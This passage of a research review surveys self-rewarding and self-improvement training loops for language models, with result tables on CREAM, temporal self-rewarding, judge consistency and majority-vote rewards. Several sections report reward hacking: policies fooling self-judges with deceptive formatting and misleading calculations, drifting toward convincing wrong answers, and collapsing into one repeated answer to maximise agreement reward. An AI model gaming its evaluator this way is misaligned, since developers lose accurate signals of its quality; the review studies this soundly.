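These theories give good reason to expect that a model can make better use of what it already has, but they don't guarantee that it will learn anything new. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. A model that knows the rules of algebra may learn to solve problems it almost never solved before, and a solution could even be new to everyone, but the model found it by searching through what follows from what it already had. It can't find the result of an election held after its training data ends that way.

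*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system had to discover the hidden mechanism behind some data. When it trained only on its own output, its accuracy at continuing the data ended at 53.8%, about where it had started. With an independent check on its proposals, accuracy reached 99.0%.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They argue that several methods of self-improvement work by making a model's answers to many different questions consistent with each other. If a model judges that town P is north of Q, Q is north of R, and R is north of P, at least one of these judgments must be wrong, and the model can restore consistency by changing the one it is least sure of. They prove that, among a broad group of similar methods,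 favoring coherence as measured by a pretrained model gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. This links consistency to truth, but the link depends on how good the pretrained model is, because a model that had every direction backwards would still be perfectly consistent.

There is also a limit on how far any system can verify its own improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, for programs that propose changes to themselves, no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. The proof assumes that proposals can refer to the check itself and run for any length of time. With a time limit and a finite number of proposals, a perfect check is possible, but it can only verify improvements in the score the system measures.

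## Do the gains stop after a few rounds?

Self-rewarding loops usually gain the most in the first round or two. After that, some plateau on outside measures and others decline, sometimes to well below where they started. The clearest declines come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Extra rounds during a plateau only waste computing power, but during a decline they make the model worse. The developer may not notice, because the scores the model gives its own answers may not fall when their quality does.

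Yuan and colleagues listed the effect of more rounds as an open question about their loop, and most later studies stop after two to four rounds. In the meta-rewarding study, plain self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in its fourth and last round, which could be the start of a plateau or just noise. Rounds also differ in size. Yuan and colleagues' two rounds used about 10,900 preference pairs in total, while a single round in the longer run described next used nearly 9,600.

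### A run of five rounds

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran one of the longest self-rewarding loops, using versions of Llama 3 and Llama 2 with roughly 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-annotated examples from Open Assistant. Then, in each round, the model wrote five answers to every prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair for DPO.

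The scores came from the implicit reward instead of written verdicts. An answer's score was

$$\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. In the first round, the score therefore measured how much more probable the supervised examples had made an answer. The researchers chose this method because prompted judging made Llama 3 worse from the start. Its average over five tests fell from 80.24 to 77.62 in the first preference round and 77.17 in the second. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, they describe no judging examples in the seed data, which may be part of the reason.

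All five tests have known answers. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA cover science, SIQA covers social situations and GSM8K has math word problems. The training prompts included questions from these tests' training sets, without the answers. Llama 3's scores with plain self-rewarding were:

| Preference rounds | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | SIQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
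| 0 | 86.78 | 80.14 | 86.40 | 69.50 | 78.39 | 80.24 |
| 1 | 87.79 | 80.38 | 87.80 | 70.95 | 78.01 | 80.99 |
| 2 | 87.17 | 81.23 | 87.30 | 70.37 | 77.48 | 80.71 |
| 3 | 86.07 | 78.33 | 87.80 | 68.58 | 75.83 | 79.32 |
| 4 | 84.34 | 76.53 | 85.80 | 66.84 | 64.22 | 75.55 |
| 5 | 76.22 | 72.36 | 76.00 | 59.06 | 59.29 | 68.59 |

The average rose by less than a point in the first round and fell by less than a point in the second, so a study that stopped there would have found a plateau. The average then fell by 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points. You would expect the decline to accelerate if each model's mistakes entered the next model's labels, although Wang and colleagues did not test this directly.

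The weaker Llama 2's average fell without plateauing, from 49.35 to 48.00 and then to 40.08. Llama 2 13B, which is nearly twice the size, also declined, from 55.41 to 54.88 and then to 49.33.

Repeated prompts may have contributed to the later losses. The main experiment split about 21,000 prompts between two rounds, but five rounds of about 9,590 prompts each would need nearly 48,000, so the later rounds probably reused some. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the same prompts in every round and found that the length-controlled win rate dropped in the third round, both with implicit rewards and with a prompted judge. The researchers suspect that new prompts would have reduced the drop.

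Loops that update the model continuously can also collapse after a plateau. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that kept training on its own evaluations long after its accuracy had leveled off. Eventually its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising. In *RLSR* (2025), a Qwen 2.5 7B model judged its own solutions to Countdown puzzles. With some wordings of the judge's prompt, the reward it gave itself diverged from the true reward and its results were poor.

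### Declines without a self-judge

Repeated training can also lower a model's scores when the labels come from outside the model. In one version of their loop, Wang and colleagues took the labels from InternLM2, a separate reward model, with help from the tests' answer labels. Llama 3's average rose to 83.09 in the first round and then dropped to 82.12, mainly because its GSM8K score fell from 80.82 to 76.04.

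*Better, Faster* (2026) reports a similar pattern for STaR and ReST-EM, two established methods that fine-tune a model on its own correct solutions. Over five rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved on medical questions and then got worse, possibly because it had overfitted to easy examples. With the paper's own method, which collects more difficult examples, the model kept improving, but by less each round.

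Gains should level off even with perfect checking. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyze loops that train only on answers that pass a check. As the model improves, more of its answers pass, which gives it more data for the next round. This sustains the improvement for a while, but their theory also explains why it eventually levels off. Fu and colleagues' theory of self-rewarding likewise predicts that most of the benefit comes early, but it doesn't predict a decline.

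Whether the gains stop also depends on the training method. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary repeated DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% in its second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. When the reference model was a weighted combination of earlier versions of the policy, the third round reached 38.8%.

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a separate reward model, PairRM, to rank the policy's answers. They found that splitting a fixed amount of data into more rounds gave better and more stable results. So a large number of rounds isn't harmful in itself. But the answers also became much longer, and the researchers say that excessive length can eventually lower performance and prevent further gains.

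### Forced choices between near-equal answers

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfident labels. When a model writes two good answers that people would find equally helpful, the loop still labels one as better, and DPO treats that nearly arbitrary label as certain. The next model learns from it and produces its own labels, so the errors can build up.

Each model and its predecessor ranked the same five answers, and the agreement between their rankings served as an estimate of how reliable the labels were. Agreement was measured with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of answer pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked in opposite ways.

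In the plain Llama 3 loop, the supervised model and the first self-rewarded model put only 39% of pairs in the same order, fewer than random rankings would, even though the second model had just been trained on the first one's labels. The average $\tau$ between them was −0.22. They chose the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts, compared with 5% for random rankings of five answers.

Their remedy, CREAM, turns this agreement into a weight:

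$$C=\frac{\tau+1}{2},\qquad \mathcal{L}=C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

The second term is the DPO loss with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. With CREAM, the average $\tau$ between the same two stages of training was 0.46, so $C=1.46/2=0.73$, meaning the models agreed on 73% of pairs. With this weight, the loss on a pair is lowest when the chosen answer's implicit reward is about 0.99 higher than the rejected one's. In ordinary DPO, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

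These are the average scores after each of the first two rounds, starting from 80.24 for Llama 3 and 49.35 for Llama 2:

| Method | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| With a penalty on large reward gaps | 81.03 | 81.81 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
| CREAM with a fixed weight | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
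| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| External reward model | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

CREAM prevented the collapse. Llama 3's average over five rounds was 81.72, 83.37, 83.65, 83.08 and 82.73, so it peaked in the third round and then declined slowly. In the second round, CREAM beat the external reward model by 1.25 points. For Llama 2, however, the external reward model was almost 9 points better, apparently because agreement between two versions of a weak model couldn't make up for information that both lacked.

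Wang and colleagues also tried using the external reward model only for the second opinion, instead of the previous version of the policy. After one round, Llama 3 averaged 81.58 across the five tests, about the same as with the previous version. Llama 2 averaged 50.16, compared with 48.83.

It is less clear that CREAM worked by correcting near-ties. Wang and colleagues average $C$ over all prompts, so labels on near-ties get the same weight as labels on obvious cases. When they gave each prompt its own weight, the scores were lower, at 81.16 and 82.24. They attribute this to noisier estimates, which is plausible because each weight depends on only ten pairs. But if near-ties were the main problem, weights for individual prompts should have had an advantage.

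Much simpler changes also removed the second-round dip. When the researchers multiplied the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25, Llama 3 scored 81.29 and then 81.32. So some of CREAM's benefit may come from training less aggressively on noisy labels. The fixed weights they tried included 0.7, but the best fixed-weight run finished 2 points below CREAM. It is hard to see why a weight of 0.73 would work so much better than 0.7, so some of that difference may be variation between training runs.

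The value of $C$ is uncertain because the appendix gives it as 0.39, not 0.73, for the same two stages of the CREAM loop. Wang and colleagues call 0.39 acceptable, but a weight below 0.5 would train the policy to prefer the answer labeled as worse.

Labels can also be wrong when agreement is high. From the second round on, $C$ stayed between 0.81 and 0.92, while ranking accuracy never exceeded 70%. CREAM therefore gives more weight to any bias that successive models share.

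### When chosen and rejected answers become alike

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* offers a different explanation. As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, so it learns less from each preference pair. In a four-round loop with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's quality scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

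The argument concerns the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The first term in the brackets makes the chosen answer more probable, and the second makes the rejected answer less probable. If the answers were identical, the two terms would cancel and the model would learn nothing. The researchers show that the size of the bracket is at most

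$$K\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two answers and $K$ is a finite number. The factor in front of the bracket is always between 0 and 1, so the whole gradient fades as the representations converge.

The bound doesn't show how quickly this happens, because $K$ could be large. The proof also treats text as continuous, though it is discrete. Part of the argument is that $\hat r$ approaches zero as the answers become alike, but $\hat r$ is zero at the start of any DPO round in which the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, however different the answers are.

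The baseline's results don't show a vanished gradient either. In this table, the win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Self-rewarding rounds | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.96% | 8.73% | 1,324 | 6.3 | 4.81 | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 10.99% | 13.29% | 1,567 | 6.7 | 5.33 | 53.2% | 51.6% |
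| 2 | 15.71% | 17.00% | 1,789 | 7.7 | 5.60 | 54.6% | 51.8% |
| 3 | 17.08% | 17.54% | 1,865 | 9.4 | 5.74 | 54.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 1,882 | 8.8 | 5.66 | 55.0% | 51.8% |

Both win rates rose in every round while the gap between answers shrank. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, improved slightly and then flattened after the second round. Llama 3.1 thus did not show the decline that Wang and colleagues saw in Llama 3. This may be because it had learned to judge answers from 1,871 examples with written explanations before the loop began.

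#### Pairing past and future answers

The proposed remedy widens the gap by taking the two answers from different stages of training. For each prompt, the current policy and the original supervised model each write seven answers, and the current policy scores all fourteen. The current policy's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current policy scores one of these above its own best answer, the new answer replaces it as the chosen one. The researchers then train the current policy on the resulting pairs.

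Each round of this method requires two DPO runs, so the comparison is between two rounds of it and four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached a raw win rate of 29.44%, against 19.69% for the baseline. After length control, the figures were 27.94% and 19.92%. The comparison matches the number of training runs but not the total computation, since the new method samples 21 answers per prompt in each round.

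Most of the raw gain came from the older rejected answers. Without the future model, raw win rates over four rounds were 11.61%, 19.69%, 27.20% and 29.06%. This supports the idea that the contrast between answers matters, but the last round added only 1.9 points, so a larger contrast apparently delayed the plateau without removing it.

The pattern varied across models. These are length-controlled win rates, in percent:

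| Model | Start | Self-rewarding, rounds 1–4 | Temporal self-rewarding, rounds 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99 | 3.93, 2.74, 2.57, 3.37 | 4.79, 3.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.73 | 13.29, 17.00, 17.54, 19.92 | 20.48, 27.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96 | 29.42, 33.51, 33.14, 35.57 | 30.33, 38.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45 | 19.82, 21.66, 20.24, 21.53 | 27.85, 34.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 17.98, 18.97, 26.15, 25.48 | 32.11, 30.58 |

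With ordinary self-rewarding, the 3B model never improved much and Qwen gained little after its first round, but the 8B and 70B Llama models were still improving in the fourth. After each method's last round, the length-controlled win rate was higher with the remedy than with ordinary self-rewarding by almost nothing for the 3B model, 3.1 points for the 70B model, and 5 to 12 points for the other three models.

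#### Too small a gradient, or too large?

Shen and colleagues also found that a model's own answers are unusually alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity within a pair was 0.86 for Mistral 7B's own answers and 0.64 for answers written by other models. But they suspect that forcing a model to separate two similar and highly probable answers can make the gradient too large rather than too small, and that this leads to longer and less informative answers.

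Neither explanation is based on direct measurements of the gradient, and both could be partly right. A pair of nearly identical responses may produce a small gradient at first, but DPO keeps updating the model until the responses' implicit rewards differ. The model can only separate the two responses by exaggerating whatever small difference exists between them, such as a few extra sentences.

The two mechanisms should also produce different results. A vanishing gradient would leave the policy roughly where it was, so its scores would plateau. That can't explain why Llama 3's score fell from 80.99 to 68.59 in Wang and colleagues' loop. The policy must have kept changing for the worse, as they would expect if bad labels accumulate.

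### When a model's two judgments disagree

The disagreement Zhou and colleagues found between a model's written verdicts and its implicit reward did not shrink with training. In their Mistral 7B loop, the disagreement rate on new pairs was 49.5% after the first round, 50.3% after the second and 52.5% after the third.

Because this model's written verdicts were no better than chance on RewardBench, a rate near 50% is what you would expect however accurate the implicit reward was. The length-controlled win rates also suggest that the verdicts were the weaker of the two:

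| Model and source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, written verdicts | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Mistral 7B, implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| Mistral 7B, external reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
| Mistral 7B, both judgments made consistent | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, written verdicts | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
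| Mistral 7B Instruct, both judgments made consistent | 22.06% | 28.81% | 34.83% | 35.02% |

With written verdicts, both models peaked after one round and then lost most of the gain. This decline was not visible in the instruction-tuned model's raw win rate, which rose from 26.09% to 27.20% and then 28.44% as the average answer grew from 1,916 to 2,871 characters.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy trains the two judgments to agree. For each pair, the model computes the probability that the first answer is better, once from its implicit reward and once from its verdict. The verdict is an average over two judging prompts and both answer orders. When one judgment gives an answer a probability above 0.7, an added loss pulls the other toward it. The full training loss is

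$$\mathbf{1}[\text{the judgments agree}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

so DPO uses only the pairs on which both judgments favor the same answer. The model judges each pair again at every training step, so the labels keep up with the policy.

This worked better than the external reward model, but the researchers also penalized long answers and adjusted the choice of reference model. Leaving out one component at a time in the third round lowered the win rate from 24.92% to between 22.43% and 23.84%. Every version was still well above the 18.49% from the round before, so no single component explains the gain.

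On RewardBench, labels were more accurate for pairs on which the verdict and the implicit reward agreed than the labels either method gave alone. But the gains were limited to chat. Mistral 7B's GSM8K score went from 36.62% to 36.47%, and its score on MMLU's academic questions also barely changed.

### What the remedies still need from outside

| Remedy | How it changes the pairs or labels | Data from outside the loop | Rounds tested |
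|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | Softens all labels according to how well successive models agree | About 3,400 human-annotated examples and questions from the tests' training sets | 5 |
| Temporal self-rewarding | Takes rejected answers from the original model and chosen answers from a future one | 5,000 example answers, prompts from two public datasets and 1,871 judging examples checked with GPT-4o | 2 |
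| Consistent internal judgments | Drops pairs on which the verdict and the implicit reward disagree, and trains the two to match | 6,030 example answers, prompts from the Alpaca dataset and 2,000 judging examples made from 500 ranked pairs | 3 |

CREAM uses the least outside help with judging because it needs no judging examples, but it depends on a good starting model. The Llama 3 in the main experiment averaged 79.85 before Wang and colleagues trained it. When they started from a version that could not yet follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning brought the average to 34.52, and two rounds of CREAM raised it to 35.52 and then 42.67. The second round helped more than the first, perhaps because the implicit reward became more useful as the model improved.

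Temporal self-rewarding relies more on a stronger model. GPT-4o scored answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the researchers kept the examples where its scores matched the dataset's ranking. The current policy does all the judging within the loop, but it learned to judge from those examples. The researchers also note that their method can't work if ordinary self-rewarding brings no improvement, since the future model would then be no better than the current one.

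The three remedies can't be ranked by the size of their gains, because the studies used different models and tests. On questions with known answers, CREAM raised Llama 3's average by about 3 points, and temporal self-rewarding raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores on four tests by 2 to 4 points. The consistency method brought no such gain, though its training prompts had little to do with those tests. All three remedies show signs of leveling off. CREAM peaked after three rounds, and the consistency method added only 0.2 points to the instruction-tuned Mistral in the third round. With temporal self-rewarding, two of the five models had lower length-controlled win rates in the second round than in the first.

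## Does the loop drift toward answers that only look better?

A model that trains on its own judgments can learn to write more convincing wrong answers. In one experiment, a model came to accept 94% of its own answers to math problems when only 20% were correct. However, that experiment was designed to keep the model's accuracy low, and other self-assigned rewards have produced real gains, at least for a while.

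### An audit with a hidden answer key

Zhou used the word problems in GSM8K because each has a single number as its answer. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training problem. The same model then scored the correctness of each answer from 0 to 1. It saw the problem and one answer at a time, with its working, but not the correct solution. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer.

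Zhou separately checked the model's answers to all 1,319 test problems against an answer key, which never appeared in a prompt or influenced the training. These are averages over three runs:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge-truth gap | About 51 points | About 74 points |

The *judge-truth gap* is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Most of this gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted far too many wrong answers. Training added about 23 points. In longer, five-round runs, the judge still accepted about 90% of the answers, and accuracy did not clearly change.

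The answers themselves had changed. When Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess wrong answers to 128 problems, it accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from after. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. In meta-rewarding, by contrast, scores were inflated because the judge gave higher scores to unchanged answers.

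Other judges also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training. Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, Gemma 3 12B's from 76% to 92%, and the larger Qwen3-14B's from 57% to 77%. Even a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to be unanimous accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, on average. A policy can also learn to avoid a whole type of question when its judge rejects correct answers to it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used a judge that rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about capitals of former states. The policy then refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known.

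### How large can the gap get?

The gap follows from the judge's two error rates. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts $1-m$ of the correct answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

$$p=a(1-m)+(1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the judge-truth gap:

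$$p-a=(1-a)f-am\ \le\ 1-a$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, so that $f=1$ and $m=0$. It then equals the policy's error rate, $1-a$.

Before training, Qwen3-4B had $a=0.209$, $f=0.651$ and $m=0.036$, so the gap was

$$0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036\approx0.515-0.008=0.507$$

After training, $f$ was 0.906 and $m$ was 0.035. With an accuracy of 0.202, the gap is

$$0.798\times0.906-0.202\times0.035\approx0.723-0.007=0.716$$

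This is a little below the average gap of 0.735 because the error rates come from the run with the mildest drift. The largest possible gap was $1-0.202=0.798$, and the average was about 92% of that.

The limit is mostly arithmetic, since a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. The interesting finding is how close the gap came to the limit. Less accurate policies are more exposed, because the gap can reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

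### When did the model drift?

Qwen3-4B can solve far more than 20% of these problems, but Zhou lowered its accuracy by turning off extended reasoning and requiring a short structured answer. In this format, the gap after training was 53 to 64 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

When Qwen3-4B reasoned normally, it solved 84% of the problems in a variant of GSM8K, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them, so they added little to the gap. On TruthfulQA, where 89% of the model's answers were truthful to begin with, the gap was −4 points, so the judge slightly underrated the answers.

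A model that still makes many mistakes can accept too many of its own wrong answers even when it reasons normally. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned normally when it wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and about 30% of them passed hidden tests. As the judge of its own programs, it had an acceptance rate 27.5 points higher than the pass rate. When it could choose from 16 programs for each problem, the gap between the two rates grew to 59 points for the programs it chose, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The experiment involved no training, but it shows what happens when a process selects for the judge's approval.

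The drift also depended partly on chance. Zhou ran the loop on GSM8K five times with Gemma 3 12B, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 65% to 81–86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. The drifting runs also produced longer answers, and the token limit cut off 40–44% of them, up from 14%. The reason the runs diverged is unclear. Llama 3.1 8B drifted less, possibly because its judge was strict, accepting only 13% of wrong answers at the start.

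To test whether the judge's verdicts caused the drift, Zhou trained another policy in the same way but used the correct answers instead of the verdicts to choose the pairs. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge-truth gap changed by less than 1 point. With the judge's labels, acceptance rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. The drift therefore came from the verdicts, not from DPO. But even perfect labels added only about 3 points, so the setup left little room for improvement, and the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against self-judging than the rising acceptance rate.

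### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge had instructions to solve each problem independently. Even when a stronger prompt told it to recompute the answer and to reject the policy's answer if unsure, it accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The rate fell to 1.2%, about one wrong answer in a sample of roughly 90, when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two and could accept only a match. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases, so the drop didn't depend on hiding it.

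Answering first works because the judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Let $s$ be the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, then

$$f\le 1-s$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so it should have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. Under the recompute prompt it accepted 71.9%, ten times that limit. It can't have been solving the problems independently, even though it was prompted to.

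Zhou then used a similar method as the training reward, with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the drift, but the policy's math accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The method needs a judge that can solve the task. In the coding experiment, answering first reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. A judge that can't solve the problem has no good answer to compare with, and may reject a correct program because its own is wrong.

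This requirement is harder to meet in an ordinary self-rewarding loop. The same model solved 93% of the math problems as a judge but only about 21% as a policy, because Zhou had restricted the policy's answers. If both could reason normally, the judge would tend to fail on the same problems as the policy. If it solved only 30% of the problems that the policy got wrong, it could accept up to 70% of the wrong answers, even if it always answered first. Zhou acknowledges that the protection weakens when the two make the same mistakes.

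The answers must also be easy to match. A judge can easily check whether two numbers are equal, but two good summaries can have hardly a sentence in common, so a judge that wrote its own summary first would still have to decide whether the other one was as good. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work. The *EvoLM* rubric that specified a maximum area of 144 already worked in much this way.

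### Gains from a frozen judge

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) got better results from self-assigned rewards in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (also known as *RLSR*). They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge received only the final solution, not the reasoning around it, so the policy had less opportunity to influence the judgment.

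Simonds and colleagues tried four judge prompts on the number puzzle Countdown. The policy learned to exploit the three less explicit prompts with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. With the most explicit prompt, performance improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked every solution.

They also trained the model on integrals. The judge accepted about 10% of wrong solutions and rejected about 10% of correct ones. Over time it accepted more of the wrong solutions, but the policy kept improving. Some of these errors may not be real, because the checking program could reject a correct solution for its formatting.

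Finally, the model generated its own practice problems, solved them and had the frozen copy judge the results. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, reached 43% before leveling off. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8% improvement over the original model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the difference means little. The practice problems were also variants of the exam's problems, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of integrals.

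The judge can be worse than the policy at solving these problems and still help it improve. With GPT-4o as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored 42%. This is probably because integrals are easier to check than to find. To check one, you can differentiate it and see whether you get the original function.

### Rewarding agreement

Another way to train without an answer key is to reward the policy for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded those that gave the most common result (majority voting). This requires no written verdicts. It can work because the most common of 32 answers is correct more often than a typical single answer.

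They trained the model separately on three sets of math problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the sets, it improved by a similar amount to a model trained with the correct answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, it at first improved almost as fast as it did with correct answers. But its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving.

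The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward, because if all 32 responses to every problem give "1" as the final answer, every response matches the majority. The pattern was similar with the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. *Co-RL* (2026) also reports that prolonged training on majority answers leads to collapse.

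Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid this:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy on different tests peaked at about the same time, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training became much more stable, and the results were about as good as with updated labels. The policy could no longer raise its reward by changing what the majority said.
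- **Using easier problems.** The model trained for three passes on the third of DAPO where its answers agreed most often. It did not collapse, and it did about as well as a model trained with correct answers on the whole set.

Training on easier problems may only delay a collapse. The reward soon came close to its maximum, which left the model little to learn from, but Shafayat et al. say that a collapse could still happen with more training. He et al. found that small datasets also prevent collapse. Shafayat et al. saw the same when they trained on just 30 competition problems. The model settled on one answer for each problem and then could not raise its reward by changing it.

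Fixed labels also worked on factual questions. Yue and Vance rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when those samples disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well on average as training with the answer key.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that gains from rewarding a model's confidence may not be genuine, because the model could have already seen the test problems (data contamination). Agreement is closely related to confidence, so the warning may also apply to gains from rewarding agreement.

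### Why do the results differ?

| Study | Source of the reward | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | The model's verdict on an answer and its working | Word problems, with accuracy held near 20% | Acceptance rose, accuracy stayed flat |
| Simonds and colleagues | A frozen copy's verdict on the final solution | Countdown and integrals | Real gains, but only with a robust prompt in Countdown |
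| Shafayat and colleagues | Agreement among the model's own answers | Competition math | Early gains on every set, then collapse on the hardest |

Ease of checking probably explains much of the difference. A judge can check a Countdown solution with simple arithmetic, but to check the final number in a word problem, it has to solve the problem again. Zhou's judge seems to have relied on how plausible the answer looked instead.

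Another difference is that Zhou's judge saw the policy's reasoning, which can make a wrong answer more persuasive, while Simonds and colleagues showed their judge only the solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy in Simonds and colleagues' work still fooled the judge under three of the four prompts.

Majority voting doesn't reward a one-off mistake, however persuasive, because an answer is rewarded only if the policy gives it often. But the votes are the policy's own answers, so it can eventually earn the reward by giving the same answer consistently, whether or not that answer is right. Zhou's answer-first judge also compares final answers, but the policy being trained can't influence the judge's answer.

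Room for improvement also matters. In Zhou's restricted format, even the correct answers raised accuracy by only 3 points, whereas Shafayat and colleagues used a model whose accuracy could double. When a policy can easily get better at the task, a reward that is usually right may improve it for a long time before exploiting the reward's errors becomes easier than improving further. The studies differ in all these ways and in their training algorithms, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

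### Do models favor their own answers?

Self-judging would be unreliable more generally if models simply preferred whatever they had written. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes earlier research which found that leading models can recognize their own answers and tend to prefer them. Models that were better at recognizing their own answers preferred them more strongly, and fine-tuning increased both recognition and preference.

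*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that most of this apparent favoritism has a simpler explanation. Researchers usually measure favoritism by counting how often a judge votes for its own answer when the other answer is better. But a question that a judge answered badly is probably hard for the judge, so it might vote for a bad answer whoever wrote it.

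To separate the two, they replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad answer from another model. The judge's true self-preference is the difference

$$P(\text{votes for its own bad answer})-P(\text{votes for another model's bad answer})$$

where the better answer it is up against stays the same. For example, Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own worse answers to AlpacaEval prompts 37.6% of the time. It voted for other models' worse answers nearly as often, so the difference was only 4.9 points.

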